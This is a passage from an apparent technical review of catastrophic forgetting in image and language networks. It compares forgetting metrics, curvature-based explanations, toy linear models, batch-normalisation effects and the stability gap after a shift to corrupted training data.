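Here α_i is the accuracy on the first dataset after stage i, and α_ideal is the offline model's accuracy on that dataset. A score of 1 means the network matches the offline model. With one switch, the score is p_after / p_joint.

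In one experiment, Kemker and colleagues kept the labels the same but rearranged the input features in a different fixed order at each stage. An ordinary network scored 0.488 on a set of bird photographs, meaning that its accuracy on the original data during the later stages averaged 48.8% of the offline model's accuracy. The offline model's accuracy was 62.1%, so the ordinary network averaged about 30%.

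A high score can also come from a network that has barely learned the new data. On rearranged handwritten digits, a method called GeppNet had an Ω_base of 0.912, but its average accuracy on each new stage was only 24.2%. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore report forgetting alongside intransigence, which is the jointly trained network's accuracy on the new data minus the sequentially trained network's. A single average over old and new data would not distinguish failure to learn from forgetting, because 100% on the old data and 0% on the new gives the same average as the reverse.

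### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A network sorts images into two equally common classes.

| Network | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| Before the switch | 92% |
| After training on corrupted images | 84% |
| Unshifted control | 94% |
| Trained from scratch on corrupted images only | 86% |

The drop can be expressed in several ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
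|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 92 − 84 | 8 points |
| Relative drop | 8 / 92 | 8.7% |
| Share of the margin above chance | 8 / (92 − 50) | 19% |
| Absolute drop against the control | 94 − 84 | 10 points |
| Backward transfer | 84 − 92 | −8 points |

The network's error rate has also doubled, from 8% to 16%. All of these figures are correct, so a report of "a 9% drop" is ambiguous without the formula and the baseline.

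The corrupted-only network shows how much clean performance the corrupted images failed to teach, which the other comparisons can't show. It scores 86%, 8 points below the control, and none of that gap is forgetting because this network never saw a clean image. The switched network had gained those 8 points before the switch, but at 84% it no longer shows any benefit from them. If it had scored 91%, it would have kept 5 of the 8 points.

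The switched network ended at 84%, 2 points below the corrupted-only one, and forgetting alone cannot explain this gap. The network may have trained too little after the switch, or the gap may be due to chance. Either could also explain why the tissue network of Babendererde and colleagues ended up in the same position. The old weights may also have been a worse starting point than random ones.

A network's weights can retain information that no longer shows in its answers, so even a score of exactly 86% would not prove that training had erased what the network learned from the clean data.

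### Four mixtures of fish images

A study of fish shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Biologists estimate a fish's age by counting the rings in its ear stones. In *An interactive AI-driven platform for fish age reading*, Cayetano, Stransky and colleagues (2024) took a U-Net that had learned to mark these rings in North Sea images, mostly of saithe, and retrained it with different shares of Baltic cod images. They ran each version three times.

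| New images in training | Loss on the new training mixture | Loss on the old images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | improved | improved |
| 33.3% | improved | improved, but less steadily |
| 66.7% | improved | stayed about the same |
| 100% | improved | got worse |

The run with no new images is the control, since its training data did not change. The run with 66.7% new images shows no forgetting when compared with the network before the switch, because its loss on the old images stayed level. It still ended with a higher loss than the control, whose loss kept falling.

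That improvement is partly an artefact. Cayetano and colleagues measured the loss on the same images the network had originally trained on, and the control was training on those images again. They acknowledge that this makes the baseline highly optimistic. A network can lower its loss on familiar images by memorising them, without improving on new images from the North Sea. North Sea images kept out of training would have been a better test.

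The results are also in loss rather than accuracy, so they don't show how many more fish the network would have aged wrongly. Cayetano and colleagues measured accuracy in a second experiment, with six stages of retraining. Without old images in the mix, accuracy on the North Sea fish fell drastically. It stayed good when they added half as many old images as new ones. The change from saithe to cod is larger than a typical image corruption, so these effects may differ in size with noise or blur.

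### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy measures only whether the network's top answer is right. Most classifiers use a final calculation called softmax to give every category a probability, and these probabilities can change considerably before the top answer does. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) proposes six measures based on them. In its example, two models both misclassify an image from the first of four categories. Model A gives the four categories probabilities of 0.48, 0.49, 0.02 and 0.01, so it is nearly right. Model B gives them 0.05, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.15.

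Each measure is averaged over the test images and runs from 0 to 1, with higher values being better. For this one image, the formulas give:

| Measure | What it is based on | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, for comparison | whether the top answer is right | 0 | 0 |
| True-label rank | position of the correct category, on an even scale | 0.67 | 0 |
| Log rank | the same position, on a logarithmic scale | 0.50 | 0 |
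| Reciprocal rank | the same position, with most weight on the top places | 0.33 | 0 |
| Confusion margin | 1 minus the gap between the highest probability and the correct category's | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| True-label confidence | probability of the correct category | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Normalised KL | logarithm of that probability, set to 0 if it is no better than an even spread | 0.47 | 0 |

Anwar and colleagues tested the measures on a network that learned 100 categories of photographs in five groups of 20. In 31 cases, the network's accuracy on a category had fallen to 0%. The confusion margin ranged from 0.32 to 0.50 in the middle half of these cases, so the network was much closer to classifying some categories correctly than others. Confidence and normalised KL were near zero almost everywhere and added little information.

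For corrupted images, the usefulness of the measures is probably reversed. The labels stay the same after the switch, so the network may still classify most clean images correctly, and accuracy rarely falls to zero. The confusion margin and all three rank measures equal 1 for every correct answer, even when the correct label is only slightly more probable than the next. Only confidence and normalised KL can show that the network's probability for "dog" has fallen from 95% to 55%. With two categories, such as smiling and not smiling, the three rank measures are identical to accuracy.

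Ordinary loss also changes gradually and may work just as well as the new measures. Anwar and colleagues used recent trends in each measure to decide which old categories the network should practise more often. Forgetting was 53.2% when the network practised all old categories equally. Using trends in accuracy reduced it to 50.7%, trends in log rank to 44.5%, and trends in the loss to 43.7%. These results support their case for a continuous measure but give little reason to prefer the new measures to the loss.

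Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, object to performance measures more generally. Training on new data can improve some old abilities while damaging others, and accuracy gives only the net result. A model can also change its predictions for good reasons, which isn't forgetting. They propose a definition based on whether a learner's predictions are consistent with its own updates. For an image classifier, the test works roughly like this:

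1. Record the network's predicted probabilities for a set of images.
2. Label images by drawing at random from those probabilities. If the network gives "dog" 80% and "wolf" 20%, it gets the label "dog" about four times in five.
3. Train a copy of the network on these labels for k steps.
4. Repeat with fresh random labels, average the copies' predictions, and measure how far they differ from the original ones.

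The labels come from the network's own beliefs, so they contain no new information. On average, training on them should leave the predictions unchanged. Sanati and colleagues call the size of any change the propensity to forget:

Γ_k = D(q ‖ q*_k)

Here q stands for the original predictions, q*_k for the average predictions after k steps, and D for a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

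Exact Bayesian updating, which revises probabilities strictly according to the evidence, provably has zero propensity to forget. Gradient descent has a nonzero propensity even when the training data never change. In a small classification experiment, the propensity rose sharply when new categories were added.

This definition separates forgetting from improvement more cleanly than accuracy does, but it can't replace the performance drop. It describes how the training procedure tends to change a network at a given moment, not how many clean images the network now gets wrong. A network that ignored all new data would also have a propensity of zero. The loss of accuracy on clean images is still more useful for deciding whether an updated model is safe to use.

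### Seeds, error bars and training settings

Two kinds of chance affect a measured drop. One comes from the choice of test images. For accuracy a on n independent test images, the standard error is about

√(a(1 − a)/n)

In the invented example, if the test set had 1,000 images, the accuracies of 84% and 86% would each have a standard error of a little over 1 point, so the 2-point difference between them would be weak evidence of a real difference.

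The other kind of chance variation comes from training. A different random seed changes the starting weights or the order of the images, and so produces a different network. More test images don't reduce this variation, so the researcher has to repeat the training. Error bars often cover only one of the two kinds. Those of Colasurdo and colleagues, for example, reflect the choice of test questions for one fixed set of weights, and nearly all their results come from a single training seed. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained ten networks for each setting, so the spread in their results includes variation from training.

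Repeated runs can't correct a comparison in which something besides the data has changed. Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, trained a drone detector on three sets of thermal images in turn. Almost all the drones in the third set were tiny or small. The detector's mean average precision (a detection score from 0 to 1) on the first set fell from 0.673 after the first stage to 0.640 after the second and 0.068 after the third.

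The size of the drop here depends on which scores are compared. The score of 0.068, taken when the detector did best on the new images during the third stage, is 0.605 below the first-stage score and 0.572 below the second-stage score. By the end of the third stage, the score had fallen to 0.017, about 0.656 below the first-stage score. Nguyen and colleagues subtract in the opposite order from Chaudhry and colleagues, so forgetting makes their "forgetting measure" negative instead of positive.

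The loss after the third stage was about 18 times the loss after the second, but the change in drone size may not be the whole reason, because the training also differed:

| | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against forgetting | a frozen copy of the earlier detector served as a teacher | none |
| Batch size | 64 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Random seeds | 3 | 1 |

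Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge these differences and warn against treating the 18-fold gap as the effect of drone size alone. They still think the training settings are an unlikely explanation, partly because the damage was concentrated in large drones, which the third set lacked, while detection of tiny ones barely changed. Their own scores on the first set give this argument less support than it seems:

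| Drone size | After the second stage | After the third stage | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.018 | 0.001 | 94% |
| Small | 0.559 | 0.060 | 89% |
| Normal | 0.684 | 0.079 | 88% |
| Large | 0.494 | 0.000 | 100% |

The detector could already find almost no tiny drones, so the small absolute drop in its score on them is a floor effect. The drop was worst for large drones, but the detector also lost nearly nine tenths of its score on small and normal ones. Such a widespread drop could have come partly from the new settings or from the loss of the teacher.

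The detector also learned the third set poorly, with a best score of 0.083 on it. A control run that continued training on the earlier images, with the third stage's settings and no teacher, would show how much of the damage came from the new data. Training another detector from scratch on the third set would show whether those images were too hard to learn from.

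## How training on corrupted inputs lowers accuracy on clean ones

Suppose a network has finished training on clean images and then takes one gradient step on corrupted ones. A standard approximation, the second-order Taylor expansion, gives the effect on its clean loss:

L_clean(w + Δ) ≈ L_clean(w) + g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here Δ is the change in the weights and g is the gradient of the clean loss. H, the Hessian, is a grid of numbers that gives the curvature of the clean loss in every direction, meaning how quickly its slope changes. For a step on corrupted images, Δ = −η g_cor, where g_cor is the gradient of the corrupted loss. The clean loss therefore changes by about

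−η (g · g_cor) + ½ η² g_corᵀ H g_cor

The product g · g_cor is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and a step on corrupted images then tends to lower the clean loss too. This is likely early in training, when the network can learn something about dogs even from a blurred photo of one. Once the network has converged on clean images, g is close to zero and this benefit almost disappears. The curvature term remains, and it can't be negative at a minimum of the clean loss, so a small step can only raise that loss or leave it unchanged.

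This applies to the clean images the network trained on. On clean test images the slope may not be quite zero, so a first step on corrupted images could still help a little.

### Distance and curvature

The same expansion can cover a whole period of training if Δ stands for the total move since the switch. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, use it this way to approximate forgetting as ½ ΔᵀHΔ. This is the same as

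damage ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature along that direction)

For example, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but only by 0.005 if the curvature is 1.

If successive steps point the same way, the distance the weights move is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. Doubling either one quadruples the damage to performance on clean images, because the damage grows with the square of the distance. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel, and the damage grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Either way, the growth slows as the network fits the corrupted images and its gradients shrink.

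A high learning rate is therefore risky after the switch but can help before it. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that training with large steps tends to settle in wide, flat minima, where later updates do less damage. They tested this on handwritten digits with rearranged pixels, comparing "stable" training settings, which favoured flat minima, with "plastic" settings, which did not.

| Forgetting of the first task | Second task: stable settings | Second task: plastic settings |
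|---|---|---|
| First task: stable settings | 1.61 | 4.77 |
| First task: plastic settings | 12.45 | 19.37 |

The settings for the first task mattered more. A developer who prepares only for the second stage would miss most of this benefit.

The expansion is reliable only for small changes in the weights. Watts, Li and colleagues tested it in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), using small language models trained first on general text and then on computer code. For each model, they calculated ½ ΔᵀHΔ from the change in weights and compared it with the actual rise in loss on general text. The two were close at small learning rates, but at large ones the formula usually overestimated the rise, so it worked as a rough upper limit.

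Watts and colleagues also trained some models with sharpness-aware minimisation. This method takes each gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training toward flat regions. In one comparison, learning code raised the loss on general text by about 0.1 for a model trained this way and by 0.5 for a model trained normally, though both learned the code equally well. The curvature along the path was also lower for the first model. With a larger model, the method reduced forgetting after training on two mathematics datasets and an instruction dataset but not after training on music, possibly because a minimum can be flat in some directions and steep in others.

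This also helps to interpret two results that seem to count against the curvature explanation. *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) kept the first task fixed, varied the second, and concluded that the first task's curvature only partly explains forgetting. The formula implies this, because different second tasks move the weights by different distances and in different directions. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the curvature limit loses its meaning when the weights move far, but finds that sharper minima still go with more forgetting then. Curvature therefore seems to help predict forgetting even where the formula is no longer accurate.

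*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured a drawback of smaller learning rates in a language model trained on facts about invented authors.

| Training method | Accuracy on the new facts | Average change on four general tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.5% | 0 |
| Standard learning rate | 83.5% | −9.6 points |
| Small learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 points |
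| Learning rate adapted to the loss | 83.3% | +0.1 points |

The small learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but also much of the learning. The adaptive method takes smaller steps when the loss on the new data is high. It is based on a proof that, under some conditions on the network, the damage from one step is at most roughly proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current loss. This bound is linear in the learning rate, while the damage in the expansion depends on its square, because the proof covers the worst case over all old examples and doesn't assume that the network has converged. Even at a minimum, where the gradients of the individual examples average to zero, a step can raise the loss on one example and lower it on another.

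The last row of the table also shows that models can learn the new facts equally well but forget very different amounts. Forgetting therefore depends on which parameters training ends at, as well as on how well they fit the new data. Two small models show when there are parameters that fit the new data without causing forgetting, and when there aren't.

### Noisy inputs: the best solution moves

In a simple example, a model has a single weight w and predicts y as w times x. The true rule is y = w\*x, and the inputs x have mean 0 and variance 1. Training on clean data gives w = w\*, with no error. After the switch, the model trains on x + n instead of x, where n is independent noise with mean 0 and variance s². The labels stay the same.

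The average squared error on the noisy data is

(w\* − w)² + s²w²

The s²w² term is the error that comes from multiplying the noise by w. A smaller weight reduces it but fits the true rule less well. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

w = w\* / (1 + s²)

On clean inputs, this weight has an average squared error of

(w\* − w)² = w\*² × (s² / (1 + s²))²

| Noise level s | Best weight on noisy data | Error on clean data |
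|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 w\* | 0.04 w\*² |
| 1 | 0.5 w\* | 0.25 w\*² |
| 2 | 0.2 w\* | 0.64 w\*² |

The model that minimises error on noisy data is less accurate on clean data than one fitted to clean data. Earlier training does not affect the final weight, since a model that starts from zero and is trained only on noisy data reaches the same one.

The learning rate affects only how soon it gets there. For s = 1 and exact gradients, the clean error after the switch, as a multiple of w\*², is:

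| Steps after the switch | Learning rate 0.05 | Learning rate 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.0025 |
| 5 | 0.113 | 0.042 |
| 20 | 0.244 | 0.193 |
| 100 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Halving the learning rate cuts the damage after one step to a quarter, as the expansion predicts, but after 100 steps it no longer helps. A short experiment with a small learning rate can therefore make corrupted data look safer than it is.

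Something similar could happen in an image network. If noise destroys fine texture but leaves broad outlines visible, the network does better on noisy images by relying less on texture. It then also relies less on texture in clean images, where texture is still informative.

The one-weight model exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it has to treat every input the same way. Noise is usually visible in a photograph, so a large network could learn to use texture in clean images and ignore it in noisy ones. But when all the training images are noisy, keeping the method for clean images does not lower the training loss.

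### Overlapping inputs: new learning overwrites the old solution

Now suppose that one set of weights fits both the old and the new data perfectly. The model has two weights and outputs w · x, and the correct label for any input x is again w\* · x. The only training inputs are a and b, two vectors of length 1 with an angle t between them.

1. The model starts at w = 0 and trains on a until it fits. The gradient for a single input is a multiple of that input, so the weights can move only along a. They stop at w₁ = (w\* · a) a.
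2. Let p be an arrow of length 1 at a right angle to a, so that b = a cos t + p sin t. The model has learned nothing about the direction p, so its output on b is too low by (w\* · p) sin t.
3. Training on b moves the weights along b by exactly this amount.
4. Since b overlaps with a by cos t, the output on a also changes, by (w\* · p) sin t cos t. That output was correct before, so the whole change is error.

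The squared error on a is therefore

(w\* · p)² sin²t cos²t

The formula for distance and curvature is exact here. The squared distance moved is proportional to sin²t, and half the curvature along b is cos²t:

| Angle between a and b | Squared distance | Half the curvature | Error on a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 15° | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 75° | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
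| 90° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

(Distances and errors are multiples of (w\* · p)².) If the inputs are nearly identical, there is little left to learn from b, so the weights hardly move. If they are at right angles, the weights move a long way, but in a direction that doesn't affect a. Forgetting is greatest at 45°, where training on b still moves the weights a lot and the change interferes with a.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, prove the general version for linear models with any number of weights and many examples per task. They describe the overlap between two tasks by a set of angles θ. With one round of training on each task, they find that the average loss over both tasks is at most

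½ cos²θ sin²θ

for whichever of the angles gives the largest value. This agrees with the small model. The ½ appears because they average over both tasks and the loss on the second is zero, and they limit the length of w\* to 1, so (w\* · p)² is at most 1. They also prove that there is no forgetting, whatever the labels, exactly when every angle is 0° or 90°.

If training returns to the old data, alternating between the two tasks until each has been used twice, the limit falls to ½ cos⁶θ sin²θ. Its peak drops from 0.125 to about 0.053 and moves from 45° to 30°. With further repeats, the angle at which the limit peaks approaches zero, because alternating between nearly identical tasks corrects the remaining errors very slowly.

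Evron and colleagues also show that a long sequence of different tasks can cause almost complete forgetting, even if each task is very similar to the one before. In their construction, most of the early tasks lie almost at right angles to the last one. They designed this sequence as a worst case, but it shows that small changes between neighbouring tasks do not always prevent severe forgetting.

Their proofs assume that a single linear rule fits every task, which rules out the damage in the noisy-input model. Researchers can use joint training to distinguish the two kinds of damage. Training on a and b together eliminates the error in the overlapping-input model, but in the noisy-input model with s = 1, training on an equal mixture of clean and noisy data still leaves a clean error of 0.11 w\*². In a real network, high clean accuracy after joint training therefore suggests that the drop in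 accuracy came from overwriting.

### Normalisation layers

Many image networks can also lose accuracy on clean images without any change in their trained weights. They contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature to a standard range:

output = γ × (feature − mean) / (standard deviation) + β

Training adjusts γ and β by gradient steps, like other weights. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. At test time the network may receive a single image, so it uses running averages from training instead. A common rule moves each average a tenth of the way toward the current batch's value at every training step.

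After the switch, the old value's share of the average is multiplied by 0.9 with each batch, falling below 10% after 22 batches and below 1% after 44. From then on, the network normalises clean images with the statistics of corrupted ones. Suppose a feature has an average of 5 in clear weather and 8 in fog, with a standard deviation of 2 in both. A typical clear image gives (5 − 5)/2 = 0 before the switch but (5 − 8)/2 = −1.5 afterwards, so the later layers receive a value that only an unusual clear image would have produced before.

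Gradient descent doesn't update these averages, so this happens even with a learning rate of zero. In all other cases a network forgets only when its weights change, and the loss expansion doesn't cover this exception.

Pham, Liu and Hoi (2022), in *Continual Normalization*, measured the effect by training a small network on five tasks in turn, each with a different rearrangement of the pixels in images of handwritten digits. They then recalculated the normalization averages from the training data of all five tasks, without changing the weights. Forgetting fell from 18.65 to 15.13 points, so the averages accounted for about a fifth of it.

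The effect can be much larger when the weather changes. Kalb and Beyerer (2023), in *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene with one of 19 categories, such as road, car or person. They trained it first on photographs from clear, dry days and then on photographs from one other condition, keeping the categories the same. They scored it by mean intersection over union, which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover, and averages this over the categories. Before the switch, the network scored 72.0 on the clear-weather scenes.

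| Later training | Clear-weather score afterwards | Score after recalculating the averages | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 38.8 | 58.2 | 58% |
| Night | 45.9 | 58.6 | 49% |
| Snow | 42.2 | 51.3 | 31% |
| Fog | 44.0 | 49.7 | 20% |

Kalb and Beyerer recalculated the averages from a mixture of clear and bad-weather images. Using only clear images might have restored more of the lost accuracy. The rest of the loss, which is most of it in fog and snow, presumably comes from the trained weights.

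A network can keep separate averages for each kind of image. *An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions* (2022) describes a method that stores one set per weather condition and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Putting the old set back restores the old network exactly, so there is no forgetting. As with separate networks, this requires identifying the weather first.

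*Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2022) found that batch normalisation improved results when the categories changed but the images' overall statistics stayed similar. It increased forgetting when those statistics changed a lot, as they did with the rearranged digits. It probably also increases forgetting when the change involves fog, noise or contrast, since these alter the brightness or fine detail of every image.

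Transformers usually avoid this problem because their normalisation layers calculate the statistics from each input separately. In Kalb and Beyerer's comparison of pretrained networks, a transformer lost 11.1 points after training on rain, while a convolutional network of similar size lost 22.5. They caution that other differences in design or training could explain the gap. Normalisation may also partly explain why Babendererde and colleagues' face and tissue experiments gave different results, if their U-Net used batch normalisation, as many U-Nets do.

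### Early layers and later layers

The early layers of an image network respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours, and the later layers combine them into objects. Kalb and Beyerer looked for the damage by joining two networks. They passed a clear-weather photograph through the early layers of the network that had trained on bad weather, then fed the output into the remaining layers of the original network. The score stayed high if the original layers could still use that output.

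For fog and snow, the score fell sharply at the first layers, rose a little deeper, and then declined gradually. Kalb and Beyerer conclude that changes in low-level features are a major cause of forgetting. The rise qualifies this conclusion, because later layers can't restore information that the first layers have destroyed. The early features must have changed into a form that the original layers couldn't use but the retrained network's next layers partly could.

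Their other experiments support the focus on low-level features. They trained the original network on clear images with randomly altered colours and contrast, so that its early layers learned to depend less on them. One scheme reduced the later accuracy loss from 26.1 to 15.1 points for night images and from 28.0 to 14.7 for fog. Recalculating the averages then helped only slightly or did harm, which suggests that the early features had become more stable.

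Early layers are also where a network can best adapt to corruption. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and then adapted it to CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted version, with a small number of labelled images. They retrained one block of layers at a time and kept the others fixed. Retraining only the first block gave almost 3% higher accuracy on new corrupted images than retraining everything. The best block depended on what had changed:

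| What changed | Example | Best part to retrain |
|---|---|---|
| The pixels | noise or blur | first block |
| The kinds of object within a category | different vegetables under "vegetable" | a middle block |
| The link between features and labels | every label swapped for another | last layer |

Lee and colleagues explain that each change in the data requires retraining only part of the network. With few training images, retraining the rest can replace useful features with patterns that occur in those images by chance. The advantage of retraining only the first block shrank as they added more images.

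These scores are for corrupted images, so they don't show whether retraining the first block preserves accuracy on clean ones. It may not, because the later layers were trained on the block's old features. The block where retraining most improves accuracy on corrupted images could also be the one where it most reduces accuracy on clean images. Testing both networks on clean CIFAR-10 after retraining would settle this.

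Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, came to what looks like the opposite conclusion. They taught networks five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories and then the other five, and looked for the source of the forgetting in three ways:

- They compared each layer's response to images before and after the second task. The early layers had changed little and the later ones a lot.
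- They froze the early layers during the second task. The network learned it almost as well, so it hadn't needed to change them.
- They reset some layers to their earlier values after the second task. Resetting the later layers restored much more accuracy on the first task than resetting the early ones.

The reset is the most direct evidence, because it undoes a change and measures the benefit. The other two tests show where the network changed or needed to change, which isn't necessarily where the damage came from.

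The difference in the data can explain why the studies disagree. Photographs of cats and lorries are made of the same edges and colours, so a network that moves from one set of categories to another can keep its early layers and rebuild the later ones. When images are corrupted, the categories stay the same but the edges and colours change, which puts more pressure on the early layers to change. Lee and colleagues found this pattern within a single study, so different networks or methods are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

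The name of the shift isn't a reliable guide to which layers will change most, though. In a second experiment, which Ramasesh and colleagues describe as a shift in the inputs, the broad category labels stayed the same but the kinds of object within them changed. The later layers again changed most. Like blur, this resembles covariate shift by the usual definition, but the photographs were still clean. Asking which features have changed is therefore more useful than asking whether the labels have.

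A change in the first layer alters the input to every later layer, so those layers can respond differently even if their own weights haven't changed. Resetting one block at a time to its state before training on blurred images, then testing the network on sharp ones, would separate these effects better than comparing responses. The reset would have to include the normalisation averages, or they could hide the benefit of restoring the weights.

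### Training more of the network

If damage depends on how far the weights move, training fewer of them should reduce it. In *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026) varied how many of an image network's eight blocks were trained, from only the last one to all eight. The network learned to recognise clothing in five stages, with two new categories in each. A standard protection against forgetting penalised changes in its old outputs.

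As more blocks trained, gradient size and forgetting both increased, and the link between them became stronger. Most of the other four protection methods showed a similar pattern, with a few exceptions. For one method, training three blocks caused more forgetting than training six, even though it produced smaller gradients.

This fits the loss expansion, since a gradient over more weights tends to be larger and lets the network move in more directions. But two things weaken this evidence. The depth of training could affect both gradients and forgetting without one causing the other. Iordache and colleagues also used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, so a gradient twice as large doesn't move the weights twice as far.

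There may also be a floor effect, because the blocks that didn't train kept their random starting weights, and a network with seven such blocks may learn each task poorly. Starting from a fully trained network would remove this problem.

For corrupted images, which blocks the developer trains may matter more than how many. Iordache and colleagues always froze the earliest blocks first. This protects the low-level features that Kalb and Beyerer found to be vulnerable, but it also prevents the network from adapting in the blocks where Lee and colleagues found adaptation most useful. Even when a block's weights are frozen, its running averages will keep updating on the corrupted images unless the developer freezes them too.

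## How the drop develops after the switch, and whether suddenness matters

A single test at the end of training can't show how a drop developed. Accuracy on clean images may have declined slowly, or it may have collapsed within a few updates and then partly recovered. In *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every update. They found that performance on old data fell sharply right after a switch and then recovered partly or fully, a pattern they called the stability gap.

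Most of their networks used replay. Every batch combined new examples with an equal number of stored old ones, which helped the network recover. When they trained on new data alone, severe forgetting again began within the first few updates. Recovery is less likely without old data in the batches. For example, the face network of Babendererde and colleagues did not regain what it lost in the first rounds.

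### Measuring the lowest point

Let a_n be the accuracy on an old dataset after update n. De Lange and colleagues define two measures:

minimum accuracy = the lowest a_n after the network has learned the old dataset

windowed forgetting = the largest a_m − a_n within any w consecutive tests, where m comes before n

They average the results across datasets when there are several. They use windows of 10 and 100 tests, and the shorter window identifies the fastest drops in performance. Windowed forgetting also works when nobody knows when the switch happened, for example because a camera failed unnoticed.

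Łapacz, Marczak and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, later expressed the fall as a share of the starting accuracy:

normalised gap = (a_before − a_min) / a_before

Suppose accuracy is 90% before the switch, falls to 54% within five updates and recovers to 87% by the end of training. The end-of-training formulas give a drop of 3 points. The minimum accuracy is 54%, windowed forgetting is 36 points and the normalised gap is 40%.

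These measures depend heavily on how often the researcher tests. In one experiment, De Lange and colleagues kept the same 126 categories but changed the style of the images between clip art, paintings, photographs and sketches. The minimum accuracy was 9.6% with a test after every update and 15.8% with a test after every hundredth update. In another experiment, testing every hundred updates missed a collapse to zero in two of five runs.

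Frequent testing can exaggerate the drop, because the lowest of many noisy results is usually too low. On handwritten digits that arrived two categories at a time, windowed forgetting over 100 tests was 20.8 points with the full test set, 21.2 with 1,000 images per test and 27.8 with 100 images per test. Testing a control model just as often, with no change in its training data, would show how much of an apparent dip is noise.

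### The rotation experiment

De Lange and colleagues used rotated digits to test how the stability gap depends on the size of the shift. Their networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in three stages, each with all ten digits at one fixed angle. The first angle was −90°, and each later stage turned the digits by a further 10°, 30°, 60° or 80°. The total rotation stayed below 180° so that a rotated 6 would not look like a 9. The memory held 1,000 old images, and each result is an average over five seeds.

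| Rotation per stage | Minimum accuracy | Windowed forgetting (10 tests) | Forgetting at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 94.3% | 3.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 30° | 89.3% | 5.1 points | 4.6 points |
| 60° | 77.3% | 12.8 points | 8.7 points |
| 80° | 69.2% | 17.8 points | 9.8 points |

The last column shows the average fall in accuracy on the two earlier angles, from just after the network learned each one to the end of training. Between 60° and 80°, this average fall grew by only 1.1 points, while windowed forgetting rose by 5.0 points and minimum accuracy dropped by 8.1.

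From 10° to 80°, the minimum accuracy fell by 25.1 points and the final average accuracy by 6.6. The final average somewhat understates the loss on older angles because it includes the newest angle, which the network has had no time to forget. If accuracy on the newest angle stayed the same, the two older ones lost an average of 9.9 points, which is still much less than 25.1.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much of the loss was temporary. They imply that the networks reached about 97% on each new angle. If so, accuracy on the old angles had recovered from its lowest level by about 3 points at the end with 30° rotations, and by about 18 points with 80° rotations. From 30° to 80°, the temporary loss therefore grew about sixfold, while the lasting loss only doubled. The pattern was different at small angles, where going from 10° to 30° raised forgetting at the end by 3.9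 points and windowed forgetting by only 1.6.

Rotation, like corruption, changes the inputs and keeps the labels, but it destroys almost no information. The same network can in principle classify digits at every angle, so a large recovery is possible. The recovery may be smaller with heavy noise, which destroys more information.

Whether a temporary drop in accuracy matters depends on how people use the model. If a hospital tests an updated model before releasing it, only the final accuracy affects patients. If the hospital keeps using the model while it trains, patients could receive answers when its accuracy is lowest.

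### The gap with all old data still in training

De Lange and colleagues explain the gap by dividing the gradient into a part from the new data and a part from the old. When a network has converged on the old data, that part of the gradient is close to zero, so the replayed examples hardly affect the first update after the switch and the new examples determine its direction. As the weights move, the error on the old examples rises and their gradient grows. The network then starts to learn them again, so on this account replay protects old knowledge partly by restoring it after performance has dropped.

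The same problem affects methods that penalise changes to important weights. The penalty is zero at the switch, because no weight has moved yet. Two such methods also showed a stability gap on digits rotated by 80°.

Accuracy drops even when the network replays all the old data instead of 1,000 images, so an imperfect sample of that data cannot be the only cause. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, trained a network on five sets of small photographs, one after another, and replayed every image from the earlier sets at each stage. Its accuracy on the first set still fell severely when a new set arrived. De Lange and colleagues had already found the same with digits, although the fall was smaller when the memory held all the old data.

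With full replay, the training objective already covers all the data, and the network eventually performs well on all of it, so the drop must arise from the path the weights take during training. Hess and colleagues point to earlier studies that found a straight path of low error between the old weights and the weights after joint training. Gradient descent seems to leave this path and pass through weights with higher error.

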